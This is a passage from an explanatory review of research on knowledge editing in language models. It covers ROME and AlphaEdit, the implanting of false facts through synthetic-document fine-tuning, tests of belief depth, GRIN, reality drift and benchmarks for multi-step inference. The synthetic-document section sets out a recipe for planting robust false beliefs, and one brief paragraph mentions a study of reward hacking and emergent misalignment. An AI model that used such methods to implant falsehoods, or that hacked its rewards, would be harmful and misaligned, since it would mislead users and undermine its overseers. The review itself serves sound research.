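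Cai and colleagues then switched off the updates for the fact they were testing and left all the others in place. On average, the original answer again became more likely than the new one, while switching off a matching set of unrelated updates made no difference. The new answer therefore depends on a small, identifiable set of entries, and anyone with access to them can undo the edit. But switching off an update restores the old entries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the network still stores the original fact while the edit is active.

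## Overriding facts by training on documents

Direct editors like ROME start from a single sentence, while synthetic document fine-tuning imitates how a model first learned its facts, from many different texts. Researchers have one language model write thousands of documents that treat a false fact as true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary text.

### From a false fact to a training set

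Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and direct editing. One of their false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). Their procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the false fact and its setting. A text of several paragraphs gives background, reasons and consequences, such as why a hotter oven makes a better cake.
2. Have a language model list types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), think of specific documents within each type, and write them.
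3. Have the model criticise and revise every document.
4. Put a short tag at the start of each document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train an adapter to predict the next token in all of these texts, except for the tag itself.
6. Question the trained model without showing it the tag or any of the documents.

The setting in step 1 specifies details that a fact alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity followed a different law. CounterFact records don't include such settings.

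The tag and the web pages stop the model from bringing up cakes everywhere. Some researchers also filter the documents. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suggest having a language model grade the documents for accuracy and unwanted implications. It is also hard to keep the documents varied, and at one point theirs contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times.

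Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens, which cost around $80 to generate. Models typically began to adopt a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Making the documents state the fact more directly and agree with each other helped a lot. Making them more realistic or attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference.

Variety in the training documents mattered mainly for indirect questions, which required the model to use the fact. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did much worse on these questions but about as well on direct ones. A model could have the same weakness and still score high on CounterFact's paraphrase prompts.

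### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They test it in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks and reasoning that don't mention it? One test asks for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. A model that thinks cakes bake at 450°F should expect ovens to wear out sooner when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
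- Robustness: does the model keep the fact when someone tells it to examine its beliefs, asks it to criticise a text that contains the fact, or argues against it?
- Internal representation: do the model's hidden states for the false fact resemble those for true statements?

The third test uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state h and calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

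The researchers choose the weights w and the number b so that the probe separates true statements from false ones about subjects unrelated to the implanted fact. They then apply the probe to that fact. The edit passes if the probe classifies the false version as true and the original as false.

They implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3:

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
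|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The 2024 uprising against Assad failed |

The last group is a poor test of overriding because the model has no original answer to replace. The unedited model often favoured the false versions already, since the real events were surprising.

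For prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the best one. For direct editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Generality | Robustness | Ordinary linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good, except on egregious facts | Poor | Mostly reads the false fact as true |
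| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Document training | Good, weaker on egregious facts | Good, except on some egregious facts | Mostly reads the false fact as true |

In the Kansas example, voters actually rejected the amendment. When warned that they had been "finetuned on something false", the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the real result. The model trained on documents still repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In debates with another model, it defended this result with details from its training documents.

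In a test on six facts, letting the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reason for up to about 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on whether it recovered the truth. The model switched between the true and false versions during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. Larger models also adopted false facts at least as readily as smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

Training implanted egregiously false facts much less robustly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text. These facts also needed more varied training data. For example, one false fact was that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment, which reviewers then skip. The model's open-ended answers were consistent with this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only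 50% of the time after training on 2,000 documents repeated for the same number of steps. The probability the model gave a false fact before training was a good predictor of whether the training succeeded.

The ordinary probe provides weak evidence of belief, because it gave similar results for prompting and document training even though the model gave up prompted beliefs under pressure. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They then trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it failed on all the events after the end of the model's training data and on three of the five events before that point.

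Even where the stricter probe succeeds, the model may not disbelieve the fact. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features related to what is normal or unusual. It also picked up features for hypothetical scenarios, which are harder to dismiss as evidence of disbelief.

The comparison also puts direct editing at a disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to force long stories into the short subject-and-object format that AlphaEdit requires. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact brought no consistent gain. AlphaEdit is therefore bad at implanting stories, but these results are weak evidence of how well it edits a simple fact such as Tim Cook's employer.

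The generality scores may also fail to penalize a model that never brings up the implanted fact, because the judge compares each answer with the true and false versions, and Slocum and colleagues discard answers that don't clearly fit either. This could explain why Højmark and Scheurer had more trouble. Their models recalled implanted facts when asked directly but often didn't use them in tasks. Removing the tag helped, as did writing documents closer to the test. In their example, documents saying that European regulators like cautious programming might not affect how a model edits a particular kind of code, so the documents should mention that kind of code. This makes the model more useful for the experiment but brings the test closer to the training.

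### Contradicting what the model itself wrote

A CounterFact record takes its true answer from Wikidata, whether or not the model knows it. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, start instead with what the model itself writes. They had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, write a wiki page about a subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote the page with different names, dates and numbers, keeping the replacements consistent, so the new page contradicts what Qwen wrote even where Qwen was wrong.

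The COUNTER collection has 252 pages with altered facts. One page moves the release of the game *Resident Evil Village* from 2021 to 2034 and replaces its developer, Capcom, with the invented Aetheris Studios. A companion collection, BLANK, has 776 pages about things Qwen hadn't learned, including pages created after its training data ended.

Both collections include questions about single facts, several facts at once, and inferences such as the number of years between two games. COUNTER also has a score called fail@5, which counts a single-fact question as failed if the original answer appears in any of five attempts. This is much stricter than asking once, because an original answer with a 5% chance of appearing each time would appear at least once in 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of sets of five.

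Before training, Qwen gave the original answer at least once for 90% of the single-fact questions, and the new answer for only 3%. This makes COUNTER a more direct test of overriding than CounterFact. But an answer that appears in only one draft may be a guess. Some questions also contain replacement names. One asks for the sequel to *Voidwalker*, an invented title that replaces *Resident Evil 7*, so the model has no earlier answer to override.

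Hou and colleagues also developed GRIN, a training method with three stages. First, the model extracts questions and answers from each sentence of the documents and trains on them. It then writes more varied questions about whole documents. Finally, it answers these questions without the documents and is rewarded for correct answers.

The last stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favours those that score above the group's average:

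advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If the model doesn't know a fact, all its answers may be wrong and earn the same reward. Every advantage (an answer's reward minus the group average) is then zero, and the model learns nothing. GRIN therefore adds the correct answer to each group. Suppose the model gives eight wrong answers that earn 0.5 each for their format, and the added correct answer earns 2. The average is 0.67, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.33 and training strongly favors it. Once six of the model's eight answers also earn 2, the average is 1.67 and the added answer's advantage falls to 0.33. The model then learns mostly from its own attempts.

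Each pair of figures gives the percentage of correct answers on BLANK and then COUNTER:

| Method | Single fact | Several facts | Inference | fail@5 (COUNTER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11 / 3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 90 |
| Self-Tuning, which trains on fixed answers | 55 / 35 | 11 / 8 | 7 / 30 | 38 |
| GRIN without the added answers | 5 / 23 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 16 | 25 |
| GRIN | 52 / 55 | 21 / 34 | 32 / 42 | 24 |
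| Document in the prompt | 77 / 84 | 35 / 43 | 37 / 45 | 3 |

With Self-Tuning, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, accuracy on single facts was 20 points lower when the facts contradicted the model's prior knowledge. COUNTER's questions were easier than the others when the document was in the prompt, so the drop suggests that prior knowledge interferes with learning new facts. GRIN showed no such drop.

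On average, however, GRIN scored higher on COUNTER (44%) than on BLANK (35%). This doesn't show that replacing a known fact is easier than learning a new one, because the untrained model had a similar gap when given the document in the prompt (58% and 49%), and BLANK has three times as many documents to learn. Comparing training methods within each collection is more reliable than comparing the two collections.

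Even with the full GRIN method, the original answer came back at least once for 24% of the questions, which is its fail@5 score. Without the added answers, the score was almost the same, at 25%, but the model gave the new answer to only 23% of single-fact questions on COUNTER. Training can therefore suppress the original answer without replacing it with the new one.

Hou and colleagues repeated the COUNTER experiment with Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model. GRIN scored 42% on single facts, against 40% for Self-Tuning, and the two had nearly identical fail@5 scores. GRIN's large advantage on single facts may therefore be specific to Qwen. COUNTER is also a less direct test for Llama, because its pages contradict Qwen's account rather than Llama's.

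### What else the training changes

Training a model on thousands of documents about one fact can make it bring up that fact where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents describing very good trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model then mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The tag and the added web pages greatly reduced such remarks but didn't eliminate them. The model also often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs.

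The fact leaves traces even when the model processes unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues compared a small model's average hidden states on ordinary web pages before and after training without these precautions. When they translated the difference into words, many of the words related to the implanted fact. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied the problem with five of the same false facts, including the one about cakes, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Such traces would make hidden changes to the model unrealistically easy to find.

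Training on documents can also damage a model more generally, because researchers usually start with a finished assistant. Developers make an assistant by taking a base model, which the initial training produces, and teaching it to hold conversations and follow instructions. This step is called post-training, and training on documents afterward can partly undo it. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2–10% of answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trailed off into gibberish after document training, though another model had almost no such problem.

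In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) also found that the training can make a model worse at telling fact from fiction, an effect they call reality drift. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents meant to give it unusual behaviours, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. On average, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, although the documents weren't about him.

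Their remedy, grafting, trains the adapter on the base model and then adds the resulting weight change Δ to the finished assistant:

grafted model = post-trained weights + Δ

This is roughly what would have happened if the documents had been part of the original training, but it avoids repeating the post-training. Nutter and colleagues tried it on five false facts with Qwen3-14B:

| Model | Adopts the false facts | General abilities | Separates real from made-up | Decisiveness |
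|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents on the finished assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, at an earlier point in training | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The separation score is the average probability that real things are real, minus the average probability that made-up things are real. Decisiveness measures how consistently the model prefers one option to another. It is zero if the model chooses each option in every pair half the time, and a pair contributes 80 if the model prefers one option 90% of the time.

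General gullibility is unlikely to explain most of the success in implanting false facts. Reality drift could make false facts seem easier to implant than they are, because a model that accepts Harry Potter as real might accept any other claim too. But grafting got the model to adopt the false facts about 82% of the time while preserving most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

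The tag also reduces reality drift, but it weakens the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach. Højmark and Scheurer removed it because they wanted the model to use the fact more often. Researchers who want a fact to influence behaviour widely may have to accept more unwanted changes elsewhere.

### Has the model changed its belief, or is it playing along?

Training on documents that state a new fact might replace a model's old answer, or it might teach the model to give the new answer in some situations and keep the old one for others. If the documents say that cakes bake at 450°F, both kinds of model would give that temperature when asked for a recipe. Their answers should differ when something gives the second model a reason to return to the original answer.

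For comparison, Slocum and colleagues prompted a model that had not been trained on the documents to act as if a false fact were true. The prompted model did well on simple questions but much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. They then set up situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. On subtle facts and on events before the end of the training data, the prompted model reverted to the truth far more often than the model trained on documents. This is good evidence that document training does more than teach a model to pretend when told to.

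Warnings in the training data had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as synthetic and false, and even listed which claims were wrong. The model could recognise the warnings when asked, but it still adopted all but the egregiously false claims. When they instead trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, the model gave its original answers once they removed the instruction. It had apparently learned to state the false claims only when told to pretend.

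In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B treat any fact in a special field of the system prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about false facts, putting the relevant fact in that field before each document. They counted a response as successful only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

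They also used the Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief inside the model. This tool translates hidden states from the middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce. When the original model worked with a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" became more prominent. In the trained model, the lens's output for a false fact in the special field looked much like its output for a true one.

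Yet the model had never trained on these particular facts, so its weights presumably still held the original answers, and removing the new fact from the prompt should bring them back. The lens can show that a model isn't treating a statement as false at that moment, but not that the original fact is gone. The belief was also weaker under pressure than in models trained on documents about one fact. Sutradhar and Roger note that you can't tell from behaviour whether a model believes something or is going along with a prompt, at least for facts about the model's own situation.

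When Slocum and colleagues gave a document-trained model a search result with the true account, it often returned to the truth. But a model without that training often adopted the falsehood when given a search result with the false account. Models give a lot of weight to sources that look authoritative, so a change of answer in this test is weak evidence of what they believed before, including whether the trained model had only been playing along.

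Training on documents can also fail to change behaviour that ought to depend on the belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training tasks are scored. Learning to do this can make a model behave badly in other situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The study trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. This did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. But the documents taught a view of how to judge an action, so the result may not extend to facts about cakes or elections.

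One option is to treat belief as something a model can have in part. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" and that the main problem is how to measure the ones that matter. On that view, training on documents changes many of these tendencies when the new fact is plausible, since the new answer also appears in other tasks, other languages and arguments. It changes fewer when the fact is egregiously false, and the model seems to keep enough of its old knowledge to recognise the error when it looks for one.

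Neither case shows that the original fact was removed from the weights. Slocum and colleagues didn't focus on whether a determined adversary could extract it. The automated search that recovered answers from "unlearned" models would be a harder test than any debate, because it can try strings of tokens that no human opponent would think of.

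## Whether a new fact changes the answers that follow from it

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. The nearest metro station should be one of Rome's, but we can't say which without knowing where in the city the tower stands. We also can't infer from the new location why anyone built the tower.

Logic alone doesn't require the answer "Italy", because a model could also be consistent by placing Rome in France. We reject that option because it would contradict far more of what the model has learned, such as the language Romans speak and the location of the Colosseum.

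A benchmark has to mark each answer right or wrong, so it needs a rule for which other facts change when a new one is introduced. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that finding such a rule is an old problem in philosophy, called belief revision, that still has no agreed solution. Suppose we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it often isn't clear which one that is.

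Answers about likely consequences are also hard to grade. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much.

### An invented world with known answers

Hase and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inventing a world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. For example, where someone studied affected their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of text about this world and trained a small language model on it from scratch.

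A separate statistical model counted the same facts and worked out what a rational reader should believe after each edit:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

The sum runs over all the schools. Suppose that after an edit, a model assigns a 95% probability to a woman having attended University A and 5% to University B. If 60% of A's graduates and 10% of B's are politicians, the probability that she is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 57.5%.

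Hase and colleagues then edited the language model with a rank-one adapter. The edited model gave the new answer to every edited prompt. But when the edit should also have changed a dependent fact, such as the person's occupation, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. Before editing, it had agreed with the statistical model on 97% of these facts.

The language model had only 83 million weights and was already bad at basic logic. For instance, its probabilities for a statement and its negation often didn't add up to one. A larger model might do better with the same editing method, so the 1% result is weak evidence about the models people use.

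### Three benchmarks and their rules

Cohen and colleagues wrote the rules for their benchmark, RippleEdits, by hand. For each of 54 relations, they listed the other relations that depend on it and how to work out the new answers. Changing someone's mother, for example, also changes their siblings, aunts and uncles. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and leads to six kinds of question:

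| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | A sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | Prince |
| Two steps, edited fact first | The profession of Prince's sibling | Carminowe's profession |
| Two steps, edited fact second | A sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Carminowe |
| Another name for the subject | A sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | Carminowe |
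| Other answers that remain true | A sibling of Prince who is not Carminowe | Tyka Nelson |
| Unrelated property | Prince's mother | Same as before |

If Prince and Carminowe are siblings, they presumably share a mother, but even this small edit leaves it unclear whether she is Prince's original mother or Carminowe's. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same. Yet their rule that siblings have the same mother could just as well give Prince a new one.

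They tested only edits that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on edits to popular subjects, for the three kinds of question that most directly require a new inference:

| Method | Logical rule | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 22.0% | 37.4% | 16.2% |
| New fact in the prompt | 57.2% | 85.1% | 67.6% |

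In a sample of 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits, only 20.5% repeated the original answer. Another 45% were non-answers such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and the rest were otherwise wrong or irrelevant. So an edit can stop a model from giving the answer that followed from the old fact without making it give the one that follows from the new fact.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule, changing the edited facts and keeping everything else. Each question follows a chain of two to four facts. In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville, California. Afterwards, it runs from Watt to the University of Glasgow to Beijing.

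This rule always gives a definite answer, but the answer isn't always sensible. James Watt died in 1819, so someone told that James Watt created *WALL-E* would probably assume it was a different James Watt. A model that assumed the same would fail the question.

Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. They worded each question three ways and counted a case as correct if the model answered any version correctly. The unedited model answered 40.5% of the original questions correctly. After ROME edits, it could recall every fact in the new chain in 84.6% of cases, but it answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. Writing out its reasoning raised this to 19.9%.

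A second set of questions used real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. After ROME's edits, the model always gave the new fact, but it correctly answered only 0.3% of the chained questions, or 11.3% when it reasoned step by step.

The unedited 40.5% is not an entirely fair comparison. GPT-J's training data may include plenty of text that names the prime minister's wife directly, so the model could answer the original question without combining two facts. No such text exists for a made-up chain. The edited model therefore has a harder task, so some of the drop would probably remain even with a perfect edit. Zhong and colleagues corrected their main set of 3,000 cases in September 2024 because some edits conflicted, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

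Questions in MQuAKE spell out each step, but people often ask questions that leave the steps implicit. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, therefore built ReCoE, a set of about 5,000 questions that require a model to compare, sort, count, add, subtract, or find the largest or smallest of a group. For example, a model must say whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The true answer is the Blackhawks, by six to five.

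Software reverses the answer by swapping the two teams in the supporting facts. For counting and arithmetic questions, it changes the numbers. Hua and colleagues measured how often a model switched from the correct original answer to the correct new one. With step-by-step reasoning, a 33-billion-parameter model switched 54.8% of the time when the new facts were in the prompt, but 12.5% of the time after fine-tuning on them.

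### Why edits fail to spread

Hua and colleagues split the task into two parts:

P(new answer | question) = P(new facts | question) × P(new answer | question, new facts)

To reach the new answer, the model has to recall the relevant new facts and then reason correctly from them. If it recalls them 15% of the time and reasons correctly in 80% of those cases, it reaches the new answer 12% of the time.

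Fine-tuning mostly damaged the first part, recalling the facts. The training did work in that the 7-billion-parameter model assigned higher probability to the new sentences than to the old ones. Its reasoning stayed coherent in 81.4% of answers, compared with 87.4% before. But the facts it stated while reasoning often contradicted the new ones. This resembles the experiment with invented capitals, where a model had stored a fact but couldn't retrieve it in another format.

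MEMIT damaged both parts. Only 15.1% of the model's answers were coherent after the edits, which suggests the edits broke something more general than recall. ReCoE's facts also suit MEMIT poorly, because the method requires a simple subject, relation and object, and many of the facts describe events or have several correct objects.

Two-step questions create another problem for methods that edit particular layers. ROME writes the new location at the end of the name "Eiffel Tower", in a middle layer. If a question refers to the tower only as "the landmark Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair", the model first has to work out which landmark this is, and by then it may already be past the edited layer. Yamin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biran and others, which found that models tend to combine facts successfully when they identify the intermediate subject in an early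 layer.

The RippleEdits results give this explanation mixed support. For popular subjects, ROME did worse on LLaMA when the edited fact came second, as the explanation predicts. But for randomly chosen subjects, it scored 49.5% when the edited fact came second and 35.5% when it came first. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines the two positions separately, with 240 questions where the edited fact comes first and 359 where it comes second. It also varies which layer is edited and tries redundant edits.

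Much of this research still uses old models. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) uses MQuAKE to compare a newer editor, CHECK, with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning. It tests them on GPT-J, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, all released by 2023. Better scores on these models would show that editing methods have improved, but not whether current models are better at drawing conclusions from edited facts.

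Researchers have also moved from editing single sentences to editing whole passages. *给大模型做知识编辑这件事，为什么能把事实说对，却答不对问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase, describes models that can recite an edited passage but fail when asked about one fact in it. Suppose a passage says that a data scientist, Zhang Wei, joined a start-up in 2019. The model reproduces the whole passage but gives the wrong year when asked when he joined.

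*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) argues that teacher forcing, in which a model trains by predicting each word from the correct earlier text, keeps it from learning the later facts in a passage. The earlier text makes those facts easier to predict, so the training may treat them as nearly learned when the model is only relying on the context. Before any editing, the training error fell from the start of a passage to its end, even when the researchers shuffled the sentences. But any language model predicts better with more context, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the later facts go unlearned.

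The proposed remedy, FOVEATED, makes the earlier text a less reliable clue. Most current models mark a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so the comparison depends on the distance between the two tokens. During editing, FOVEATED shifts the apparent positions of the earlier text by random amounts. A name ten tokens back might seem to be 25 tokens back in one round and four in the next. The sentence the model is learning keeps its positions. The model therefore has to learn each fact in a way that works for many arrangements of the context. After the edit, the positions return to normal.

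This could help a model answer a direct question about Zhang Wei, but it doesn't train the model to work out anything else from the fact, such as whether he joined before the pandemic.

### Suppositions in the prompt

When the prompt states a new fact, the model doesn't have to store or recall it, but still has to combine it with what it already knows. Yamin and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, on which guessing would score 50%. They used GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 worked examples, and GPT-5, which they could not fine-tune.

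| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known information | Given that heavy rain causes flooding, does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds new information | If heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, does it improve his health? | 60–75%, or about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts known information | If heavy rain makes deserts expand, does it help cacti grow? | Close to 50%, slightly higher after fine-tuning |
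| Is irrelevant | Given that fatty food causes heart attacks, does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Yamin and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail. It may ignore the premise and answer from memory, or it may apply the premise to questions it has no bearing on. They suspect that the training that makes commercial models truthful also makes them less likely to accept false premises.

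The results for contradictory premises may partly reflect unclear questions. If heavy rain makes deserts expand, cacti might benefit from the expansion, or the rain might still rot their roots. Hase and colleagues described this difficulty. The prompt for direct answers even invites the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so near-chance accuracy could mean that the models made different assumptions from those behind the benchmark's answers.

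To rule out the effects of commercial training, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial network of facts until they could combine two facts they had never seen together. They then fine-tuned the models on three kinds of question, in equal numbers:

- The premise changes the first step: "If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?"
- The premise changes the second step: "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?"
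- The premise is irrelevant: "If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?"

(The artificial network has no real cities, but its questions have this structure.)

The models soon learned to repeat the last item in the premise. This always gives the right answer to the second kind of question, because "Italy" is already in the prompt. Copying gives the wrong answer to the third kind, and the models never did well on it even though it made up a third of their training. The well-known question about Paris and Italy is a weak test on its own because a model can pass it by copying.

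Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the failure. When Yamin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models to write out the steps between two stored facts, with no false premise, accuracy reached 100%. When they mixed the counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst question type. The models could evidently learn when to apply a premise from these questions, but fine-tuning on them afterwards taught the models a shortcut. Llama 3.1, a real model with 8 billion parameters, also got worse at ignoring irrelevant premises after fine-tuning.

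### When the prompt contains everything

Some tests supply every fact that a model needs, so it only has to reason from the text and keep its own knowledge out of the way. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, did this with CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 logic problems about categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Here is an argument of the kind they use:

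- Either all Siamese are cats, or all cats are Siamese.
- Some Siamese are not cats.
- Therefore, all cats are Siamese.

The argument is valid, although its conclusion is false. Across CounterLogic and five other datasets, 11 models averaged 72% when the content agreed with what they knew and 58% when it didn't, a gap of 14 percentage points. Longer chains of reasoning made little difference to the gap on CounterLogic, but it depended heavily on the form of the argument. For "either … or" arguments like this one, the gap was about 32 points.

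The 14-point drop measures a bias towards believable conclusions, and may overstate how much worse the models reason overall, because the comparison uses only valid arguments. A model that rejects every implausible conclusion will do badly on valid arguments with false conclusions but well on invalid ones.

Joishy and colleagues halved the gap to seven points by first asking each model whether the conclusion was true in the real world and then, in a separate prompt, whether it followed from the premises. Average accuracy across all the problems rose by four points. Putting both questions in a single prompt brought no improvement. They think the separate first step helps a model set its knowledge aside.

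In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) used longer texts and added false trails, made up of extra passages that lead to wrong answers. They started with questions that require two to four facts, such as who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A language model replaced every intermediate and final answer with an invented one and rewrote the supporting passages to match. It then wrote the false trails, with one branching off at each step.

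This is how often two of the models gave exactly the right answer:

| Passages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Rewritten with invented answers | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Rewritten, with false trails | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

In the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower on the full test, at 44.3%. It scored about 45% on questions with two or three steps and 41% on those with four.

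Yun and colleagues attribute the models' lower scores on the rewritten passages to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. But a model that misses a step may still answer correctly on an original passage because it has memorised the answer. Memorisation can't help in this way when the answer is invented. Gemini's eight-point drop could come from losing this help, from errors in the rewritten passages, or from memorised facts interfering with the new ones. Counting how often the models gave the original answer for a rewritten passage would help to separate these explanations.

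### Weights or prompt?

Most of the direct comparisons favour the prompt, often by a wide margin:

| Test | Model | New fact in the weights | New fact from outside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RippleEdits, average of all tests | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 53% (ROME) | 82% |
| RippleEdits, average of all tests | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 63% (ROME) | 75% |
| MQuAKE, one case at a time | GPT-J, 6 billion | 20% (ROME) | 39% (MeLLo) |
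| ReCoE | Tülu, 33 billion | 12% (fine-tuning) | 55% |
| COUNTER, inference questions | Qwen3, 4 billion | 42% (GRIN) | 45% |

The advantage of putting new facts in the prompt is largest on ReCoE, where the model has to compare or calculate with several of them. As model size increased from 7 to 33 billion parameters, the score there rose from 31% to 55% with the facts in the prompt, but stayed between 11% and 14% after fine-tuning.

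Most of these tests unfairly favor putting new facts in the prompt, because the researcher supplies exactly the facts the question requires. In practice, a system has to find them. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues built for MQuAKE, keeps the new facts in a separate list. It splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer each from what it learned in training, looks up the closest fact on the list and corrects the answer if the fact contradicts it.

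With GPT-J, MeLLo scored 39% when the list held the facts for a single case, about the same as the unedited model on the original questions. Its score fell to 14% when the list held the facts for 3,000 cases. With GPT-3.5, a stronger model, it fell from 52% to 31%. MEMIT still did worse with GPT-J, at 5%, but MeLLo's lead was much smaller. On real changes, MeLLo's score with GPT-3.5 fell much less, from 91% to 86%, even with all 1,868 cases on the list.

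GRIN's result on COUNTER shows that better training can also narrow the gap. But GRIN's training includes varied questions about each document, so the model may have practised some of the inferences before the test.

Synthetic documents work in a similar way. Slocum and colleagues' models could use an implanted fact in Fermi estimates, but the training documents had already described many of its consequences. Whoever describes the false fact also decides which other facts change, so the model has less to infer.

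## Why firmly held facts are harder to override

Some facts are harder to change than others, whatever method researchers use. In the tests of belief depth, training on documents worked least well for egregiously false claims, such as a different law of gravity. One explanation is that the new answer has to compete with the original, so an intervention that overrides a weakly held fact may be too weak for a firmly held one.

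In *The Override Gap*, Cheng and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Let ℓ(y) be the logit that the unmodified model gives to an answer y, and δ(y) the amount by which the intervention changes that logit. Then

prior margin = ℓ(o) − ℓ(o*)

intervention margin = δ(o*) − δ(o)

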